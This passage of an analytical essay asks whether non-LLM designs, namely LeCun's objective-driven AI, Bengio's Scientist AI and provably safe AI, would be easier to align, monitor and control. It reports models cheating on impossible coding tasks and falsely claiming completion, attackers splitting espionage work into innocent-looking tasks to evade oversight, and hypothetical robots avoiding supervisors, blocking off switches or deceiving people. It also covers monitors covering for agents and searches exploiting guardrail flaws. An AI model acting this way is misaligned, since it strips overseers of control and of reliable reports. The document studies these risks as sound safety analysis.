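Every model that Chen and colleagues' agents improved was itself a language model, and the agents' methods suggest that a different system would be harder to improve. About 74% of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. To reduce flattery, for example, the agents usually got the model to produce honest answers and then trained it on those. This works only if the model can already behave well some of the time. LLMs can, but a system trained only on its own experience might have no good behaviour to train on.

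The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published work, the agents closed 20.7% of the flattery gap, down from 29.4%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. This reliance matters because a new architecture would begin with almost no published research on how to align it.

It would also need new tests. When the agents aimed at only one test, their methods didn't generalise well. Researchers would therefore need several good tests for each failure before such agents could help much, and they would have none for a failure that nobody had thought of.

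### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AIs that do alignment research could mislead people unintentionally. They point out that much of this research has no clear measure of success. Someone has to judge what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and people often get this wrong. If developers train these AIs to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

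Some of these mistakes might be strange, such as an AI saving a test for secret plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see the name. Others are already familiar. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

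Even correct papers can add up to the wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose people start out thinking that a new AI is as likely as not to be plotting against them. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten assume that the AI gets its character from human writing, as an LLM does. If there is a 10% chance that this is false and that the papers therefore tell us nothing, the risk is

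0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times as high. The numbers are invented, but a change of paradigm could make many findings about LLMs fail together.

An abrupt breakthrough could also disrupt the wider plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan works best if each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, and a breakthrough would make that gap much larger.

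### Byrnes's objection to AI help

Byrnes thinks that help from the new kind of AI would come too late, because by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it could also easily invent superintelligence. Building superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while aligning it would take difficult new ideas. He also argues that an unaligned AI would have no reason to solve alignment properly, and at best would try to impress people with its answers.

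LLMs could help make the new system safe. They already exist, and they could start work while the new method was still a weak prototype. Byrnes welcomes such help but expects LLMs to remain ordinary research tools.

Chen and colleagues' results count somewhat against Byrnes's view. Their agents chose their own methods and did no better when started from a human researcher's idea. An LLM judge also rated the agents' best methods about as original as the human ideas on the two failures where the researchers compared them. But the agents always had a score to improve, and Byrnes is talking about problems where nobody knows what to measure.

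Someone would also have to direct LLMs to work on safety. Byrnes guesses that people put perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort into making reinforcement learning agents more powerful as into making them safe. If the owners of LLMs kept the same priorities, most of the research LLMs did would also go into making AI more powerful.

Hua suggests that trusted LLMs could also supervise the new system while it works. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes objects that checking a small sample of its decisions wouldn't save much effort. If an AI has spent six months building a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the AI has learned. He also thinks a supervisor that learned all this might change its own goals along the way.

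This objection is strongest if the supervisor has to judge whether a decision is wise, and weaker if the supervisor only has to notice a bribe or an attempt by the AI to copy itself. Even then, the supervisor needs to see enough of the project. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* describes a case in which attackers got Claude to help with cyber espionage by splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. A new AI could use LLMs in the same way, even if every one of them were well aligned.

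### The same help speeds up the breakthrough

LLMs that can do alignment research can also help people look for the new paradigm. This matters most if they speed up the search more than the safety work, which seems likely. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can usually measure whether a change has made an AI more capable, but have to infer from indirect signs whether it is aligned. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days.

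Suppose that without LLMs the breakthrough would take ten years and the necessary safety work eight, so the safety work would be ready two years early. If LLMs make the search for the breakthrough four times as fast and the safety work twice as fast, the breakthrough arrives after two and a half years and the safety work after four, which is a year and a half late.

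## Would LeCun's objective-driven AI be easier to control?

Developers make an LLM behave well mainly by training it on examples and judgements of good behaviour. LeCun wants to build limits into how a system chooses its actions. He calls this objective-driven AI and says it would be controllable and safe by design. If he is right, a shift away from LLMs could lower the risk.

### How the design chooses an action

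LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper he wrote at Meta. The design has six parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a vector that describes the state of the world, and the world model predicts how that state will change. The cost module gives each state a number that is higher the worse the state is. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

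When the system plans, it works like this:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until the total is low.
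6. The system carries out only the first action or first few actions, then looks at the result and plans again.

In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun split the cost in two. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which the system can't alter, penalise danger in every state along the way. If G is the total guardrail cost of a state, the system looks for the actions that minimise

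C_task(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

Engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, using a method called model predictive control. LeCun notes that his system would differ by learning its world model and part of its cost module.

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee without knocking anyone over. Its task cost is the number of minutes the coffee takes, or 10 if the coffee never arrives. Its guardrail cost over the whole trip is 100 times the predicted chance of knocking someone over. The comparison of three plans below uses invented numbers.

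| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of an accident | Guardrail cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight through a crowded corridor | 1 | 20% | 20 | 21 |
| Take the longer way round | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Stay where it is | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The robot takes the longer way round, even if nobody ever trained it on this particular corridor.

However, a guardrail of this kind penalizes risky plans but doesn't rule them out. If the designers had multiplied the chance of an accident by 4 instead of 100, the crowded corridor would score 1.8 and the longer route just over 2, and the robot would pick the lower score and go through the crowd. The designers could instead forbid any plan above a certain risk, but they would have to set that limit above zero, because a robot that accepted no risk at all could hardly move near people.

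### LeCun's case for it

LeCun considers the prompt a weak way to give an LLM its objective, because the prompt's effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. Developers can train an LLM on only a small share of the prompts people might write, and have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to the rest. An objective-driven system, he said in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". The same guardrails would apply to requests nobody had foreseen, including those from malicious users.

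His Harvard lecture gives another argument against LLMs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, the formula gives only about 37%. But it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and DeepSeek's model learned to check its own steps and try other approaches. LeCun now sounds less categorical. In the lecture, he said LLMs couldn't be made non-toxic without a major redesign. In Seoul in October 2026, he said developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

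LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he also has "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He says the agents did exactly what they were asked to do, and that their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

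Better sandboxes would probably have helped. But if the agents really did what they were asked, the incident shows how much damage a system can do when its objective leaves out limits that people take for granted. An objective-driven system would also depend on its designers to include those limits. LeCun's design at least has a proper place for them, but designers could still leave gaps in the guardrails, as people did in the sandboxes.

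LeCun doesn't claim to know how to write the guardrails. In the 2025 discussion, he called this "not a solved problem" but a feasible one, and compared it to the decades of engineering that made jet airliners safe. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that airliners are among the most heavily regulated products in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis and driving also has to pass tests before anyone can sell it.

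LeCun also says developers will first build AI at roughly the level of a rat or a cat, and can work out how to make that safe before they get to human level. This argument depends on gradual progress, because developers would have little time for that work if a new method went from unimpressive to superhuman in months, as Byrnes expects.

### Actions that skip the guardrails

LeCun's paper describes a mode in which the system acts without using its guardrails. Planning is slow, and the system can plan for only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. For familiar tasks, it can instead use a policy, a network that goes straight from the current state to an action. The world model and the cost module, which contains the guardrails, then have no influence on the choice.

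The policy learns by imitating the system's careful plans. If a*_t is the action that planning chose at step t and A(s_t) is the policy's choice, training reduces the difference between the two:

D(a*_t, A(s_t))

The coffee robot might plan its first hundred trips and make later ones by habit. If those hundred trips were all in quiet corridors, the habit might not be safe in a crowd. LeCun sees the same weakness in LLMs, whose good behaviour also comes from training on a limited set of examples.

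Designers could make the world model check every habitual action before the robot carries it out. That would restore the guarantee, but the robot would lose some of the speed that makes habits useful.

The configurator creates another gap. In the 2022 paper, the cost module has a fixed part, called the intrinsic cost, which is a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

The terms never change, but the configurator sets the weights u so that the system can focus on different goals at different times. If it can set a guardrail's weight to zero, it can switch that guardrail off. Designers could stop the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights, and LeCun's later description of the guardrails as immutable suggests that he would. How to build and train the configurator was still undecided when Meta summarised the design in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems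 learn and reason* (2022).

### Writing a guardrail the system can use

A guardrail that applies to every action still works only if the cost module can detect the danger. The system learns for itself how to represent the state s as a list of numbers, and none of them is labelled "person" or "injury". Someone has to find out which patterns in those numbers mean that a person is about to fall.

For simple physical facts, this looks feasible, since Joseph and colleagues could read a ball's speed and direction from inside V-JEPA 2. But in LeCun's type of world model, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), the network that summarises a scene may drop details that are hard to predict. Meta AI says the configurator also primes perception to pick out what matters for the task. A toddler's next step is hard to predict and has nothing to do with coffee, so designers would have to make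 sure the summary kept it.

Guardrails about people's welfare are much harder to write. LeCun's paper suggests that a system could find it rewarding to see people's joy and unpleasant to see their pain. Byrnes tries to turn this into a working method in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He imagines paying people to watch video from a robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designers train a network to predict the combined score, then freeze that network inside the cost module.

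Byrnes points out that a robot could get an almost perfect score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, because they would be happy, free of pain and full of praise. He accepts that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, since LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on the subject.

A commenter replied that the cost module would receive the system's internal summary, not raw video. Byrnes thinks this might help the network cope with unfamiliar scenes, but would make the scoring harder. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score depends on which of these facts the system's internal state represents at that moment, and the people doing the scoring can't easily tell.

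A fixed guardrail also conflicts with a world model that keeps learning. Suppose the guardrail relies on the seventh number in the state to tell how close the nearest person is. After another month of learning, that information might have moved to the twelfth number. If the designers freeze the world model, the system can't learn much more about the world. If they update the guardrail, it is no longer fixed, and they have to check it again.

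Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the most abstract parts of the world model would change only between versions, perhaps as rarely as every five years, and separate networks would translate the model's states into text for people to read. As with latent reasoning, those networks would need to train on states paired with written descriptions, and someone would have to write those descriptions for a model that learned from video.

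### Predictions in new situations

A well-written guardrail can still fail if the world model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the coffee robot has never encountered a wet floor. It predicts a 0.1% chance of an accident on the longer route, but the real chance is 10%. With the correct prediction, the guardrail cost would be 10 and the total would be 12, so the best plan would be to stay where it is. The robot sets off anyway, because its guardrail cost is calculated from the model's prediction.

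LeCun hopes that good world models will handle unfamiliar situations unusually well. A teenager who has never driven on snow can predict a skid from knowing that snow is slippery, whereas a system that learns purely by trial and error might have to skid many times first. If AI could learn physics that well from video, it would make fewer dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar places. He also says that a world model's quality will depend greatly on the variety of what it has seen.

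The design has two other safeguards against bad predictions. The robot looks again after every few actions, so it might notice the first slip and stop. It can also predict several possible futures and choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. If a person steps out of a doorway in one of those futures, the robot can slow down, even if that future is unlikely.

But considering the worst case doesn't help if none of the predicted futures include the danger, and a second look helps only while the mistake can still be reversed. A robot can recover from a small slip, but an AI running a company might not discover the effects of a decision until months later, when thousands of other decisions already depend on it.

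### Searches that find the mistakes

An error in the world model or the guardrail matters more when a system searches hard for good plans. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is dangerous but looks both safe and very cheap because of such an error. If a search tries n plans at random, the chance that it finds at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance that the search includes a dangerous plan that appears to be the best is 0.1% for 10 plans, about 10% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. If it includes one, the search picks it. LeCun's preferred method could find such plans even faster, because it repeatedly adjusts a plan to lower the predicted cost instead of trying plans at random.

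Byrnes gives the example of an AI that likes films of happy people because they happen to satisfy its guardrail network. It starts editing films and discovers that certain odd textures get extremely good scores. The scores come from a flaw in the guardrail network, which the AI can't change. The AI is harmless until it realises that people may want to stop the film.

Designers could penalize any plan that is unlike those the system has seen before. Byrnes sees some promise in this but thinks the obvious versions would stop an AI from learning new things or doing research. That hardly matters for the coffee robot, which never needs an original plan. Its owner would gladly accept a slightly slower robot that used only well-tested routes. But it is a problem for an AI scientist, which is useful because it thinks of things nobody has tried.

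### Goals the designers didn't intend

Looking far ahead with a world model takes a lot of computation, so LeCun's cost module also has a learned part, the critic, which estimates future costs from the current state. The memory stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training adjusts the critic to reduce

‖IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ)‖²

where TC(s_τ) is the critic's estimate at time τ and IC(s_(τ+δ)) is the intrinsic cost that followed after a delay of δ.

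The critic can learn goals that nobody wrote. Suppose the coffee robot incurs a cost whenever someone complains, and during training only supervisors complain. The critic learns to predict a cost when a supervisor is in the corridor, so the robot begins to choose corridors without supervisors, even though none of its fixed guardrails make it avoid the people who oversee it. More experience with supervisors could correct the critic, but the robot gets little of it if it avoids them.

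Fixed costs can also lead to unwanted goals. LeCun suggests giving robots equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by flattering or deceiving people who might not recharge it. He says removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal creates similar incentives. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Byrnes adds that curiosity may be essential for learning, so it may not be possible to leave it out.

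The coffee robot's own costs show how this works. If there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off on the way, the expected task cost of the longer route rises from 2 to

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4

A robot that understood this would gain by blocking its off switch if doing so took less than 0.4 minutes (24 seconds). The designers can add a guardrail against blocking the switch, but they would also have to think of other ways a clever system might avoid being switched off, such as hiding or persuading people not to do it.

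Byrnes says LeCun's design might still lead to controllable AI if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. He objects to leaving this until last, because people could then know how to build a powerful system before they knew how to make it care about anyone. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his essay, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, as practice for finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI.

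### Parts that would be easier to inspect

LeCun's design may be easier to supervise than to make safe in advance. Ivan Vendrov argues in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that overseers could read a plan before the system acts on it. A separate check could reject any plan whose predicted states included a catastrophe. A network that goes straight from situation to action may have no explicit plan to read.

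Byrnes agrees that the separate parts are useful. Even if researchers can't read the numbers inside each part, they know which one makes predictions and which one judges them, so they can intervene in ways they otherwise couldn't. But he is much less optimistic than Vendrov about how readable the parts would be. In a comment on Vendrov's essay, he called interpretability extremely hard for this design, though even harder for others.

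The parts of the system might also take on functions they weren't designed for. Vendrov warns that if developers train all the parts together, the world model or configurator could begin to influence the choice of actions in ways that someone reading the plan would miss. Byrnes thinks a world model trained only to predict will probably remain just a world model. One commenter was less sure, because every part of the system has to optimise something to do its job.

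Vendrov doesn't think the design would be safe without further work. He expects most dangers to come from the way the parts interact with each other and the world, as in self-driving cars, so developers couldn't predict them from the design. They would have to rely on simulations, deliberate attacks on the system and careful checks of its plans. He borrows a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.999% would cost 1,000 times as much, and a developer in a hurry might not spend that much.

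### What experiments have shown so far

As of October 2026, the evidence is about prediction, not control. The best of Joseph and colleagues' probes on V-JEPA 2 still misjudged about 5% of events, and a guardrail with that error rate would be a poor safety device. The guardrail would also have to read the model's predictions, something the researchers didn't test.

Nobody appears to have published a test of LeCun's full proposal, with fixed guardrails, a learned world model and a search strong enough to look for ways around them. Such a test wouldn't need human-level AI. Researchers could build the coffee robot in a simulated office and compare the accidents it predicts with those it causes. They could then make the search stronger, change the building or let the world model keep learning, and see whether the guardrails still held.

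LeCun's company AMI Labs may provide some evidence. According to Observer, it plans to work on industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. Process control is a good place to start, because a chemical plant already has sensors for temperature and pressure, and its engineers know which readings are dangerous. A guardrail that kept a reactor below 300°C would be useful, but we would learn little from it about whether a guardrail against deceiving people would work, because no sensor can measure deception.

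## Would non-agentic, symbolic or provable designs be more transparent?

LeCun's guardrails restrain a system that pursues goals. Other researchers want to build AI without goals, make it reason in symbols that people can read, or prove that it can't do certain kinds of harm. Any of these designs could be easier to check than an LLM, though each makes a different part of the system visible.

### An AI that only predicts

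Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks today's training gives LLMs goals that nobody chose, because developers train them first to imitate people, who want to survive, and then to win people's approval. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared it to a climate model, whose forecast stays the same whatever people do in response.

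*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Scientist AI could learn from the same text as an LLM, but software would first mark most sentences as things somebody said. "This pill cures colds" would become "the manufacturer wrote that this pill cures colds". Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would enter the data as facts. The network would then learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would have to treat the truth of each claim as one possible reason why someone made it.

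Suppose the network starts with a 5% probability that the pill works. The manufacturer would certainly advertise a pill that worked, and has an 80% chance of advertising one that doesn't. Once the network has seen the advertisement, the probability that the pill works is

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

The advertisement hardly changes the probability that the pill works, but a trial would change it much more. If trials find a benefit for 90% of pills that work and 5% of pills that don't, a positive result raises the probability to about 54%. Bengio accepts that LLMs mostly reject conspiracy theories too, but he thinks they still absorb errors that most people share.

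Training would score the network only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, so nothing that happened after it made a prediction could affect its score. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A network rewarded for predicting the future correctly could improve its score by making the world easier to predict, and Bengio points out that it could do this by killing everyone.

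The network only answers questions, so ordinary computer code has to decide what to do with the answers. Before the code releases an answer, it asks the same network how much the release would raise the chance of some harm. It withholds the answer if

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a limit that people choose. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the left side is about 1.1. With α at 0.5, the code withholds it.

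Small risks can still accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, each one passes the check, but together they could add 5, raising the chance of harm from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must deal with this separately, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

### What people could read

People could ask Scientist AI about anything they can put into a sentence. For harder questions, a part called the Explainer would list the statements behind the answer. The network would give each statement a probability, and the system would calculate its answer from those probabilities. The Explainer would be less able than an LLM's chain of thought to leave out the real reason for an answer, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities.

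The network would be as opaque as today's networks. Bengio says the method works with any architecture, including the transformer, so the new paradigm would lie in the data and the training objective. The system could also answer quickly without using the Explainer, in which case there would be no explanation to read. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

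### How strong the safety argument is

The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that raises the chance of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group networks with random weights by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share among networks with similar scores. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

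The proof is short, and nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R must be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If each miss has a 1% chance and the misses are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

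They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes could be linked by a single error. If the network wrongly classified lonely people's dependence on a chatbot as harmless, it might miss nearly all the dangerous messages for that one reason. Training should correct the error if the data contradict it, but the argument doesn't cover dangers that the data don't show. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous networks among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

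### Turning the predictor into an agent

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can write a program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find which is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and repeats. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor still has none.

Bengio accepts this, and he plans to build such an agent himself because customers want agents. He worries most that the agent will learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, much as a strong search could exploit errors in LeCun's cost module. He calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless". He proposes training one network to serve as both agent and guardrail, and keeping the agent away from plans whose harm the network can't estimate reliably.

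That might work for a developer who wants the guardrail to hold. But Bengio acknowledges that it wouldn't stop someone from copying the predictor without the guardrail and giving it a goal of their own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor.

An agent that searches for the best plan would also need a more robust definition of harm, because its search would subject that definition to heavy optimisation. Bengio and colleagues say the definition needn't be perfect for their purposes, and that one able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself.

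A trusted predictor can change what it predicts, even without a program around it. If voters believe its election forecast, either of two opposite forecasts could come true. In this design, code whose rules people can audit chooses between them.

### What LawZero has built

The research LawZero lists is mostly theory, along with an experiment in which existing LLMs detected changes to their own internal activity. It doesn't include a trained Scientist AI, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for relabelling the text but doesn't give a finished method. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according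 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

Bengio wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also wants to adapt larger existing models, which costs less but loses the mathematical guarantee. His team has found that most openly available models score worse on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers tuned them too closely to those tests. A lower score after honesty training therefore wouldn't show that honesty had made the model less capable.

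### Neural networks combined with symbols

A commenter on *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argued that old-fashioned symbolic AI would be much easier to analyse than LLMs. Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, wants neural networks to guide a search for programs. Both of these designs would still include neural networks, so how much of them people could read depends on what the networks do.

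AlphaProof, the mathematics system that Silver and Sutton cite, is a working example. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

| Step | What does it | Can people follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the problem in Lean | A person or a neural network | Yes, the statement is readable |
| Choose a proof step to try | A neural network | No |
| Check the step | Lean's fixed rules | Yes |
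| Produce the finished proof | The steps that passed | Yes, line by line |

Nobody needs to know why the network chose a step, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. People only have to trust Lean's checker and make sure the Lean version of the problem matches the one they had in mind.

Most real-world tasks lack the exact rules that define a valid step in mathematics. A household robot could have a readable rule that it must stop when a person is within a metre, but a neural network would have to identify people. If the network misses a person in one of every 1,000 encounters and the robot comes within a metre of someone 200 times a day, the robot will fail to stop about once every five days.

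A program can also be readable in principle but too long for anyone to understand. Bengio expects AI systems to write code that people can't fully read, and he worries that a deceptive system could hide back doors in it.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model and a symbolic summary of it together, so that software can prove properties of the summary. The proof has to allow for differences between the summary and the world model. If the summary's probabilities can be wrong by 0.01 percentage points at each step, they could be wrong by up to 10 points after 1,000 steps. The paper sets out a research vision and argues from earlier results that its components can be combined.

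Readable symbols may help least with the most dangerous aspects of a hybrid AI, such as its aims and its judgement of people. These would probably come from the neural part, since nobody knows how to write rules for them. LLMs that write and run programs already mix neural and symbolic reasoning, and people can read such a program without learning why the LLM wrote it.

### Proving that a system is safe

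David Dalrymple and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The standard requires a system to have a world model, a specification of what safety requires, and a verifier that checks evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. This evidence can be a full proof or a weaker quantitative guarantee. The world model can leave things out, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than will actually occur.

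Suppose an AI decides each minute whether to run the pump that fills a 1,000-litre water tank.

- World model: the pump adds at most 50 litres a minute, nothing else adds water, and the gauge is accurate to within 10 litres.
- Specification: the tank never overflows.
- Limit on the AI: a small program lets the pump run for the next minute only if the gauge reads 940 litres or less.

When the pump starts, the tank holds at most 940 + 10 = 950 litres, so a minute later it holds at most 1,000. When the gauge reads more than 940, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. A tank that starts below the brim therefore never overflows, whatever the AI decides. The proof uses only the small program and the world model, so it holds even if the AI is a huge network that nobody understands.

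The proof holds only if that world model is accurate. If a worn valve lets through 60 litres a minute, the pump can fill the tank to 1,010 litres and make it overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification may also leave out something people care about. An AI that never ran the pump would satisfy it but leave the building without water. People can at least read the assumptions and test them one by one, for example by measuring the pump's flow rate.

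For an AI that deals with people, the assumptions are much harder to test. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe, because errors in memory, planning or execution can still cause harm. Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula that defines harm to people and society. His own design describes harm in ordinary language and tends to refuse when a description is ambiguous. It can therefore cover more kinds of harm, but it provides no proof about the real system.

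### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple used to lead. The agency had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. ARIA (2025) says it dropped this plan because leading models were improving so fast that it expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme now relies on ordinary AI progress for much of the skill that proofs require.

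ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme will make its software tools usable by others, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says provable security for such systems could follow if the projects succeed, so they have yet to show whether AI can help provide it.

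Software suits formal proof because a programming language defines what each instruction does. A proof could rule out some kinds of leak in an AI agent's sandbox. Such a proof would help with almost any AI that runs on ordinary computers, whatever its architecture. But it would hold only if the hardware works as described, and it wouldn't stop an AI from persuading someone to let it out.

### Whether a safer design would win

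Bengio expects most companies to adopt a design that is both safe and competitive. He thinks Scientist AI might even outperform LLMs, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because if it were true, companies would already be investing in the design. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current approach. He has since published the mathematics, so whether companies adopt the design will be some evidence about who was right.

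If the safer design is somewhat worse, companies have a reason to reject it even when society as a whole would gain from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque system earns its owner $100 million but has a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage, of which the owner pays $500 million. A safer system earns $80 million and has no accidents. After subtracting expected accident losses, the opaque system is worth $95 million to its owner but only $50 million to society as a whole, so the owner would choose it over the safer system even though society would be $30 million worse off.

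| Design | Expected gain for the owner | Expected gain for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque | 100 − 0.01 × 500 = $95 million | 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = $50 million |
| Safer | $80 million | $80 million |

The owner picks the opaque system and would switch only if it had to pay for more than $2 billion of the damage. The owner would accept a smaller difference in earnings more easily.

A safer design can also be useful alongside an opaque one. Scientist AI could check the actions of another company's agent and block those it predicts will do harm. Wiblin estimated that training a second, equally capable model as a monitor would roughly double the compute. Bengio agreed, though he thinks a guardrail that specialises in predicting harm could need less. Wiblin noted that Anthropic has its Claude Mythos model monitor itself. A monitor trained differently from the agent might be less likely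 to cover for it, but an agent much smarter than its monitor could still find ways past it.

Safety researchers also have to choose where to put their effort. Wiblin described a common view among them that patching today's models might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, four times the reduction from a better design that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that he finds even a 1% risk unacceptable.

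### Possible and likely are different claims

Even if someone can build a safer kind of AI, the next paradigm may not be a safer one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of these designs can match its rivals and, if it can, a 30% chance that companies adopt it before something less transparent. The chance that it becomes the next paradigm is then

0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

These numbers are invented too, but the second is unlikely to be close to 100%, because companies will judge a successor to LLMs mainly by what it can do.

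If LLMs stalled, companies would have less reason to keep refining current methods, and a tested alternative might get the attention that Bengio can't get now. But Scientist AI would use much the same networks and text as LLMs. If those had limited LLMs, it would probably stall too, unless its new training objective overcame the limit. Guaranteed safe AI wouldn't replace LLMs either, since it is a way of checking a capable system, which someone would still have to invent.

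## Who would make the breakthrough, and would they be prepared for it?

A safer design helps only if the people who build the next paradigm choose it. Byrnes expects those people to be researchers whom hardly anyone is watching. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. He also thinks that once they have developed the method, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch, whereas only a handful of companies can train a leading LLM.

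His argument combines three claims, about where the idea arises, who can afford to scale it up and how quickly it spreads. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a university group might have the idea but Google might train the first powerful version, or a large company might make the breakthrough in secret but have it stolen.

The number of actors matters because one careless group may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each group that trains the system has a 1% chance of losing control of it, independently of the rest. With n groups, the chance that at least one loses control is

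1 − 0.99ⁿ

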